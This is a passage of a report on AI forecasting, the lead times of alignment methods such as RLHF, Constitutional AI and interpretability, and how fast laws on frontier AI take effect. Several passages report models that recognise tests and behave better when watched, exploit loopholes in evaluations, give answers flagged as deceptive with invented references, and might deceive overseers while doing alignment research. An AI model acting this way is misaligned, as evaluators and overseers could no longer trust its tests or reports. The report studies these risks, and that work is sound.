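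A further comment gives odds for several versions of the story:

| Event | Commenter's estimate |
|---|---|
| A small team with fewer than 32 leading chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks | about 3% |
| One sudden advance equals at least two years of ordinary AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research | about 10% |
| Such an advance happens at any time before extremely powerful superintelligence | about 20% |
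| LLMs turn out to be the main paradigm, if AGI arrives before 2035 | about 65% |

The first estimate is narrower than Byrnes's forecast, which allows up to two years and more chips, so the two differ less than the 3% suggests. The commenter, who is on the slow side of the argument, expects the transition to take about six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. In the worked example earlier, a government that had prepared nothing needed four years.

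Other sceptics think a new idea would need far longer to become a working system. Some consider it extremely unlikely to happen within seven years, partly because researchers with unproven ideas can't get a supercomputer to test them on. This objection is reasonable if the brain's computation is near the high end of the estimates. Byrnes points out that LLMs barely existed in 2018, and that GPT-4 came out five years later, even without today's data centres and specialists. GPT-4 was not AGI, so the comparison doesn't show that five to seven years would be enough, but it does make "extremely unlikely" hard to defend.

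### The Riemann hypothesis as an analogy

Byrnes expected readers to object that if a much better paradigm existed, companies spending billions on AI would have found it by now. He answered with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. He wrote that perhaps it was simply hard to prove, and that it might still have a short and elegant proof, as many hard theorems do.

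On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Alpöge also tried to produce a human-readable version, but gave up on it after more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

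The proof undermines Byrnes's example. He had imagined someone insisting that a decade of heavy spending would have solved the problem, and that such a hard problem must have an extraordinarily intricate proof. Enormous spending on AI did lead to a solution, and the first proof is extremely intricate, though someone may still find a short one. Byrnes's underlying point still holds, because good people can fail to solve a problem for 167 years even though it has a solution, and the same may be true of finding the brain's algorithm.

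The proof matters more for Byrnes's claim that LLMs will help discover the next paradigm only as search engines and programming tools do, without doing the research themselves. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes a closer partnership, in which Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That makes it more likely that LLMs will help find a new learning algorithm, and so that one will arrive early in Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years. But a computer can check a proof with certainty, whereas researchers can judge a new learning algorithm only by running it, which may be very expensive. The proof is also no evidence of how quickly a new paradigm would become dangerous once it was found.

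### Forecasts from November 2026

Results like this one have changed some people's forecasts. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

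Patel's main argument is that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, and proving conjectures is only part of that. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient, so a system that tries thousands of ideas is valuable even if it never invents a theory. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February.

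Patel uses the transformer as an example. Researchers knew about attention before 2017, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. If so, automated research could shorten the wait for the next paradigm considerably, and Lindy's Law would predict too long a wait. Against this, Patel quotes an essay by Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Nobody knows whether the next paradigm is more like a proof, which a machine can find by persistence, or more like a new field. The transformer looks more like a proof, at least in hindsight.

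In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel repeats his long-held view that LLMs lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how productive they are. His forecast shows that someone can believe LLMs have the gaps that worried the AAAI panel and still expect superintelligence soon.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about what he calls a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI so fast on a fixed stock of chips that, for example, ten years of progress happen in six months. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance of a software-only singularity above 50%, and expects that faster research would soon remove weaknesses such as the models'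 need for so much data.

The two men agreed that either probability is high enough to demand a serious plan. A median is a poor basis for waiting. Erdil's median of 2040 is fourteen years away, but he also gives up to a one-in-five chance that the change comes within three years.

Paul Christiano's forecast is even shorter. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, unless developers slow down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Byrnes spends much of his post trying to rebut Christiano's arguments for smooth progress. Christiano is one of the best-known defenders of gradual progress, but he no longer thinks it will be slow.

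These forecasts are not independent. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their forecasts in response to the same METR report on how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic, and has a section on the many who remained sceptical. Three people who move their forecasts earlier after reading one report provide much less evidence than three who reach the same view separately.

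In 2022, AI Impacts surveyed a larger group, researchers who had published at leading conferences, about how fast change would come once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would become dramatically faster, perhaps tenfold, within two years after that, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The median chances of AI vastly better than people at all professions were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. AI Impacts also asked about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

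Those answers are hard to use for estimating warning time. A system that can do every human task would almost certainly already be dangerous, so the researchers were estimating how fast AI would progress after the most important deadline had passed. They also answered a few months before ChatGPT came out.

### How accurate earlier forecasts were

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Even Todd, who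 was more optimistic about progress than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, would be only 32% by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

This is a good reason to shift most forecasts of current AI earlier, but a weaker reason to shift forecasts of a new paradigm, because Todd scored predictions about test results and revenue, where forecasters had a trend to extend and extended it too cautiously. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress is also a short record, and experts have made the opposite mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists. Hinton underestimated how much of the job lies outside reading images and how slowly hospitals change. Byrnes's scenario involves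 no customers or hospitals, so it wouldn't face that kind of delay.

Nobody has a comparable record of predicting paradigms, since there have been so few, and most researchers seem not to have anticipated the last one. The AAAI report says that five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of steering a leading system's behaviour with plain English statements, even though the transformer was almost three years old by then.

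## How long alignment research takes

Several alignment methods have gone from a first paper to everyday use, and the dates are public. We cannot observe the lead time of a method that does not exist yet, but we can use these dates to see how long researchers needed to get past methods working. Getting a method working is much easier than making a very powerful system reliably safe.

### From a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

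Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main reason a chatbot answers a question instead of continuing the text. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out the version that developers later used. They wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as scrambling an egg. They posted the paper on 12 June 2017, the same day Google's researchers posted the transformer paper.

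In their method, a person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the agent then trains to earn a high predicted reward. If the reward model gives the two clips total rewards of *a* and *b*, then

chance that the person prefers the first clip = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ).

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human judgements.

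These experiments used video games and simulated robots because no language model in 2017 followed instructions well enough to be a useful test subject. OpenAI researchers tried the method on short texts and summaries in 2019 and 2020, and GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's alternative answers, and their rankings were used to train the reward model.

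Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Yet people preferred the answers of even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, obeyed most harmful requests. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. A deeper problem is that RLHF relies on people to tell good answers from bad ones, and they may be unable to do that for a system much cleverer than they are.

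Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took 4.7 years to get from its first paper to InstructGPT and 5.5 years to reach ChatGPT. But InstructGPT came only 21 months after GPT-3, which badly needed RLHF. This partly supports waiting until a system exists before working on its alignment, since nobody in 2017 could have studied GPT-3's mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, deliberately worked on existing systems because real customers showed them what worked. They acknowledged that this approach does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

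But those 21 months were enough only because the method was already three years old when GPT-3 appeared. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both papers, so OpenAI could draw on their experience with the method as well as the published work. The 2017 paper built on simpler experiments with human ratings going back to at least 2009.

RLHF also made language models much easier to sell, and ChatGPT would probably have come later without it. So alignment research can shorten the lead time as well as the response time. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse.

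### Two methods that took months

In December 2022 Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues), which describes a method that needs far fewer human judgements than RLHF. The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then had it criticise each answer according to a written principle and rewrite the answer. After training the model on the rewritten answers, they asked a model which of two new answers better fitted a principle, and used its choices instead of human rankings for harmlessness.

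Anthropic trained a model using about ten principles in place of the tens of thousands of human labels usually required for the same task. Human judges rated the model less harmful than similarly helpful models trained with human feedback. It also explained why it refused requests, whereas an earlier Anthropic model often gave evasive answers.

Anthropic launched its chatbot Claude in March 2023, so constitutional AI took about three months to go from paper to product. Engadget's *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs* describes the ten principles behind Claude as secret, and Anthropic published them only in May. Anthropic also wrote the paper, so it may have had the method working long before it published anything.

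Constitutional AI was quick to develop because most of its parts already existed. Bai and colleagues reused the RLHF procedure, a model trained with it, and a collection of harmful requests from earlier tests. They also needed a model that could recognise harm, an ability that improved as models grew. The method does not settle how to supervise a system more capable than its AI supervisor, or what to do if the supervisor has the wrong goals.

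OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught a reasoning model the text of its safety rules. OpenAI first trained the model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then showed the model the relevant rules along with each request and collected answers whose chains of thought referred to them. Next, it removed the rules from the requests and trained the model on the requests, chains of thought and answers, so that the model learned to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model with access to the rules to score its answers.

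OpenAI published "Deliberative Alignment" on 20 December 2024, 99 days after it released o1-preview. But the actual delay between the model and the safety method was shorter, because OpenAI had taught o1-preview its safety rules before the launch. On a set of difficult requests, including attempts to trick the model into breaking the rules, o1-preview gave safe answers 93% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. It also refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

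The o1 system card says that o1 kept OpenAI's earlier training in refusing harmful requests, and that the company's safety work built on methods and tests from previous language models. If OpenAI had needed to invent RLHF, collect the harmful requests and write the rules after seeing o1-preview's first results, it could hardly have finished in time for the launch.

The system card also reports that an automated monitor checked about 100,000 of o1-preview's answers, together with their chains of thought, and flagged 0.17% as deceptive. Some of these answers included a reference that the chain of thought indicated was made up. The monitor was 92% accurate on a small test set, so the percentage is only a rough guide. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, an April 2026 follow-up, attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model, the language model that developers start from,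 and suggests that a late stage of training may not fully remove behaviour learned in an earlier one.

### Eight years to look inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity. In November 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues at Google published techniques for generating pictures that strongly activate a chosen part of an image network. Some parts responded to recognisable things, such as dogs' faces, but many responded to several unrelated things.

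The same problem occurs in language models. In October 2023 Anthropic researchers trained an additional network to separate the mixed activity of a very small language model into more meaningful features. They applied this method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in May 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic used interpretability in its pre-release safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features connected with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

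That was useful evidence, since the model had behaved well partly because it recognised that it was in a test. But no interpretability method can yet produce a complete list of a model's goals, and an audit that finds nothing may have missed something.

| Method | First paper | Use with a major model | Interval | What researchers needed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | InstructGPT, March 2022 | 4.7 years | A capable language model |
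| Interpretability | November 2017 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, September 2025 | 7.9 years | Capable models and a way to separate their features |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | 3 months | RLHF and a model that could judge harm |
| Training on written rules | December 2024 | o1-preview, September 2024 | Use came first | Reasoning models and earlier safety training |

The early years in the first two rows were partly inefficient because the models that mattered did not exist yet, which someone could use to argue for waiting. But researchers also developed tools and skills in those years, and both of the quick methods depended on RLHF. The three months for Constitutional AI are therefore a fair guide to how long it takes to adapt an existing method, but a very poor one for starting a field from nothing.

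All four methods also reached major models. The list leaves out research that failed or is still unfinished, so the typical time for a new idea is probably longer.

### A four-year target that lasted ten months

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) gave one of the few explicit timetables for solving alignment. It announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, using 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI explained that RLHF would not be enough, because people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

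OpenAI's team planned to build an AI system that was roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge amount of compute. The team would use AI to help judge answers that people found hard to evaluate, and search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity. It would also train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced other experts in machine learning and safety.

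The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other groups. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said that the team never received anything close to the promised compute and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One source said that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years or only 5% a year.

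OpenAI continued safety research after disbanding its long-term safety team. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, also said they would put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. That might improve the next model, but it does less to prepare for a different kind of AI.

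The four years were a target rather than an estimate, and OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success was not guaranteed. But the team's history shows that response time depends on money, chips and managers' priorities as well as on the difficulty of the science. Anyone who relies on a burst of research after a new paradigm appears must also assume that companies will pay for it while they race to build products with that paradigm.

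In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, sketched plans for several amounts of extra time: about ten years under a strong international agreement, one to three years if the US government made gaining that time a priority, and a few months if only the leading company did. These are estimates of how much delay might be politically possible, and alignment research may need more or less time.

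*Foom & Doom 1* is more pessimistic about deliberate delay. Byrnes thinks a leading group that kept its algorithm secret might slow the last stage down to test its system, but would gain months at best. In a 2024 survey by the company AE Studio, most of the hundred or more alignment researchers who answered did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI. These researchers know the work best, but they also chose the field because they worry about the problem, and their answers don't show how many years alignment research needs.

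Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long it would take to align a superintelligence. The historical record is good evidence only of how long it takes to make a new kind of model behave acceptably in ordinary use, which is a much smaller task.

### Tests that models recognise

OpenAI's original deadline falls in July 2027, but reliable safety testing has become harder since the company set it. Models now often recognise tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that they also exploit loopholes in them, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. A model that recognises a test may still behave just as well outside it, but nobody can establish this by running more tests of the same kind.

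The response time is also hard to measure because a system may behave differently when nobody is testing it, so developers could believe they had finished aligning it long before they had. With misuse, testers can at least try to break the safeguards themselves.

### What would survive a new paradigm

Google DeepMind plans on the assumption that the current paradigm will continue. Shah and colleagues consider two ways this could be wrong. If the paradigm stops improving and nothing replaces it, many of DeepMind's plans will become less relevant, but the danger will shrink too. If another paradigm replaces it, the danger may remain or grow, and DeepMind would have to fundamentally reconsider its approach.

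They also describe a trade-off that makes this worse. Research that might lead to strong theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time, so they mostly prefer rougher methods that developers can easily add to their current training process. But the closer a method fits that process, the more likely it is to become useless when the process changes.

Later in 2023, Leike said that he did not know how to align a vastly smarter system, but that people might not need to know. They could align the next generation of models, which is a substantially easier problem, and then use those models to help align the one after. This relies on each generation being similar enough to the last for the methods to carry over, so a change of paradigm could make the approach fail even if every earlier step had worked.

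How much would carry over depends on what each kind of work assumes:

| Safety work | What it assumes | If the next systems are not LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on written rules, reading chains of thought | The system reasons in language | Mostly lost |
| Constitutional AI | A model can judge behaviour against written principles | An LLM might judge the new system |
| Interpretability | Internal activity contains separable features | Some tools carry over, but researchers must map the new system again |
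| Learning rewards from human choices | The system learns from rewards and people can judge the results | Mostly carries over |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Abilities stay roughly the same after the test | Carries over, with more frequent testing |
| Limits on access, protection against theft | Only a few developers can build the system | Carries over unless small groups can build it |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best evidence that safety work can remain useful after a large change in AI. Researchers developed it for robots and games, and it later worked on language models because it requires little more than behaviour that people can compare and a system that learns from rewards. But all these systems used deep learning, so RLHF's success shows that the method can transfer to a new application and a new design, and is weaker evidence that it would work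 outside deep learning.

The theory of reward should outlast any particular training procedure. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting human judgements during training, because otherwise the agent could exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Any system that learns by maximising an imperfect measure could exploit its flaws in a similar way, whether or not the system uses language. Knowing about this problem in advance would save researchers time, but they would still need to find a solution.

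Only some of today's evaluation practice would carry over to a new paradigm. Byrnes expects brain-like systems to keep learning while people use them. Testers might correctly find that such a system can't do something dangerous, and the system might then learn to do it a week later. Testers would still know how to choose realistic tasks and look for cheating, but their results from before release might no longer hold.

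Limits on access have a similar weakness. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their approach to preventing misuse assumes dangerous abilities will first appear in leading models from centralised developers. If Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of groups could train the next kind of system, a company's safeguards would apply only to its own system.

Byrnes argues that researchers should work out alignment methods and safe testing procedures while the next paradigm still looks irrelevant, or even before it can do anything useful. He expects that paradigm to resemble the brain, so he studies how brains learn and what motivates them. He may have picked the wrong paradigm, as anyone who prepared for capsule networks in 2017 would have. But employing a few researchers costs little compared with a training run, and some of what they learn about reward and motivation could apply to other systems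 that learn from experience.

For a change as small as reasoning training, the technical response might take only a few months, because developers can adapt their existing methods. If the next systems learn from rewards but don't reason in language, the 21 months between GPT-3 and InstructGPT are a more realistic minimum, and even that assumes somebody has already developed a suitable method on simpler systems. For a less familiar kind of system, the whole 4.7 years might not be enough.

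### Whether AI can speed up the work

AI has already shortened some alignment research. Constitutional AI replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements, and OpenAI generated the data for its method of training models on written rules without human-written answers. These methods also let developers change the rules faster, by editing a document and generating new data instead of hiring people to relabel thousands of examples.

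Shah and colleagues expect AI to help with tasks such as running experiments and creating datasets. Since researchers who make models more capable need the same tasks done, they think AI will probably speed up both kinds of research at roughly similar rates at first. That sounds reassuring, but it makes waiting riskier. If AI makes both kinds of research *k* times as fast, then waiting is enough only if

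recognition delay + response time ÷ *k* ≤ lead time ÷ *k*.

When AI speeds up research, the recognition delay does not shrink, because managers and officials still take as long to accept that a method matters. Suppose the lead time is 4 years, recognition takes 1 year and the response takes 2.5, which leaves half a year to spare. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the lead time falls to 2 years and the response to 1.25, but recognition still takes 1 year, so the total of 2.25 years is too long.

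AI may also speed up safety research less than other AI research. Chan and colleagues argue that safety is harder to measure, partly because a system might hide its misbehaviour. An AI system working to make training cheaper can check its results against a number, but one working to make a model honest has no equally good score. Chan and colleagues say there is little data on whether AI helps safety teams more or less than other teams, and recommend that companies start tracking this.

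Chan and colleagues also point out that tests of AI's research ability mostly cover software engineering and leave out tasks such as choosing which ideas to pursue. In one early experiment they cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Alignment researchers often have no standard test that could show which of two ideas is better.

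Byrnes doubts that people could trust AI's help with alignment research anyway. An AI system that doesn't care about alignment will at best try to impress the people who judge its work, and people have often found wrong ideas about alignment impressive. At worst, it will try to deceive them. DeepMind's plan faces the same difficulty. Shah and colleagues hope that aligned systems will help align their successors, but they acknowledge that monitoring and restrictions can't ensure that a misaligned system does honest research.

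He adds an objection specific to a new paradigm. He expects that by the time its systems are good enough to do useful alignment research, turning them into superintelligence will take only a little more work, while alignment will still require difficult new ideas. Researchers using the same AI help for both would therefore build superintelligence before they solved alignment. This argument depends on the last stage taking two years at most, as he expects. If useful but limited systems exist for several years, people will have time to use them for safety research.

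His objection applies much less to existing language models, and he is happy for researchers to use them. These models could already help safety researchers build tests, study simple versions of other learning systems and look for ways a reward might go wrong. Researchers can get this help before a new paradigm arrives, while people still have time to check the results.

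## How long laws and institutions take to respond

Waiting for a new paradigm to appear before responding works only if there is then enough time to pass laws as well as develop technical safeguards, and more computing power won't speed up a parliament's work. Several governments have now passed laws on the most advanced AI, and the dates of those laws give a rough idea of how long the legal response takes.

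### From proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

California needed two attempts to pass a law on advanced AI systems. The first bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of especially advanced systems assess their risks under the supervision of a new state division, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, was introduced on 7 January 2025, according to Plural's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January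 2026.

Laws in two more states, New York and Illinois, take effect on 1 January 2027. New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

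| Law | Proposed | Takes effect | Years from proposal | Years from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, entry into force | April 2021 | August 2024 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Illinois SB 315 | – | January 2027 | – | 4.1 |

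If the next method goes from first demonstration to wide use in one to two years, as seemed plausible earlier, nearly all of these laws would have come too late. The exception may be California's, which took a single year but depended on work done before 2025. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group of experts. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025, the month after the group published its final report. Newsom signed the main provisions less than three months after they were added. Counting from February 2024, when Wiener introduced SB 1047, California took 23 months.

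SB 53 also requires less than SB 1047 did. Large developers must report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and they may not punish whistleblowers, but no official can stop them from releasing a model. Many companies were already doing part of this. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents the law as a first step that will gather evidence for later regulation. That approach is sensible, but California's response is still incomplete if we measure response time until working safeguards are in place.

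Much of the delay in Europe was deliberate. Of the 63 months between the Commission's proposal and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, 24 came after the Act was in force, to give companies and regulators time to prepare. Legislators could shorten that period in an emergency, but regulators would have less time to hire people who can check compliance.

The US federal government has no comparable law to time. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) studied 684 federal documents on AI and gives three examples of measures that took 664, 445 and 435 days to get from proposal to enactment. The first was part of a flood-forecasting act and created a research fellowship that might use AI. The other two concerned AI training for government buyers and the fight against human trafficking. These examples don't establish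 the usual time for an AI safety law, because Hung and colleagues chose them to illustrate delay and give no average. They also leave out bills that never passed and the time officials needed to carry out the measures.

Loss of control has received little attention in these documents. Only 38 of the 684 mention the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, and just ten of those describe countermeasures in any detail. General laws that don't mention AI may fill some of the gap, but the collection leaves them out.

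### Writing a law before the product appears

The AI Act is the best available test of a law written before its drafters recognised a new paradigm. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its purpose. Software that sorted job applications would have been "high-risk" and subject to strict requirements, while a chatbot's provider would mostly have had to ensure that users knew it was a machine. The drafters also allowed for new technology by listing the techniques that counted as AI in an annex that the Commission could update.

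A law can cover a new AI method and still miss what is important about it. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI using a list of techniques. The transformer didn't require an update to the list, which already included machine learning. But the drafters had not provided for a model with no particular purpose, which one customer could use to write poems and another to sort job applications. They could have known about such models, since OpenAI had published GPT-3 almost eleven months earlier.

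National governments had noticed the gap and begun discussing general-purpose AI in late 2021. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT launched, they agreed on a position that left most of the detailed requirements for such systems to be settled later. The European Parliament added specific duties for the underlying models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect their own young AI companies. Negotiators agreed on binding rules on 9 December 2023.

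Legislators could fill the gap within about a year of ChatGPT making it obvious because a bill was already under negotiation and experienced people were working on it. If the Commission had started only after ChatGPT and taken as long as it actually did, its enforcement powers would have begun in March 2028. However, the year of redrafting was less than a third of the 44 months between ChatGPT and enforcement.

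The Act's older rules, which cover high-risk systems, are now behind its newer ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, less than eight months after the Commission proposed the change. The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027 for most sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Liu, 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*). The first date is 6.6 years after the original proposal. One practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were late. The amendment also strengthened parts of the law by adding two prohibitions and giving the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

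Reasoning models were a second, easier test, because negotiators had agreed on the rules nine months before OpenAI released o1-preview and did not have to rewrite them to cover it. But the enforcement powers took effect almost 23 months after that release, only about a month before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that British officials reported that autumn.

### Would the present rules cover a new method?

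Both the EU and California use training compute to decide which models need the most supervision. Compute is a practical threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts, it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model, and it spares small companies and universities. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million.

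California law classes a model as a "frontier model" if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. This count is also cumulative. For a distilled model, it includes the compute used to train the original, larger model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). So a developer can't escape either law just by moving work from the first stage of training to a later one. But neither count includes the compute a model uses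 to answer questions after its release, and much of the improvement in reasoning models has come from longer thinking when they answer.

The thresholds have worse gaps than that. For a model like DeepSeek's V3, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters active for each piece of text, multiplied by the number of pieces. DeepSeek's published figures give

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

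R1's reasoning training added little to this. The first powerful open-weight reasoning model was therefore well below both thresholds.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Above the EU's 10²⁵ | Above California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | No | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | About 3.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10²⁶ | Not disclosed | No |
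| Byrnes's hypothetical brain-like system | About 2 × 10²² | No | No |

According to backslashN, Anthropic's December 2026 figure for its own models includes reinforcement learning, so California's broad way of counting doesn't bring those models back above the threshold. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish thinks a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models. He said relying on it had already left an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and it has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more believable.

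A tenfold reduction would help for a while. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it falls tenfold in

ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years.

About fifteen months after legislators lowered the threshold, developers could train models below it that were as capable as models trained just above the old one. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller models might be equally dangerous. He then signed SB 53, which sets its threshold at the same number of operations.

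The system Byrnes imagines would be 500 times below the EU threshold and 5,000 times below California's. No reasonable threshold would include it, because regulators could not supervise every university department and small company that spends $28,000 on training, and nearly all of that work would be harmless.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an AI model gets systemic-risk status in the EU if it exceeds a compute threshold or if the Commission designates it, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. In California, a state department will recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. The EU's method is much better suited to an unexpected AI system,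 provided that somebody tells the Commission the system exists.

Whether existing rules cover a new paradigm also depends on how they define general-purpose AI. The EU recital quoted by Open Future (2025) describes a general-purpose model by what it can do and mentions several training methods only as examples, so it could easily cover a replacement for language models. The European Commission's guidelines are narrower, treating a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. A system that designed experiments or controlled machines without producing any of these might not qualify at first. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission assesses each case. It can also find that a model is too specialised for the rules. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*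 quotes the example of a speech-transcription model trained with more than 10²³ operations.

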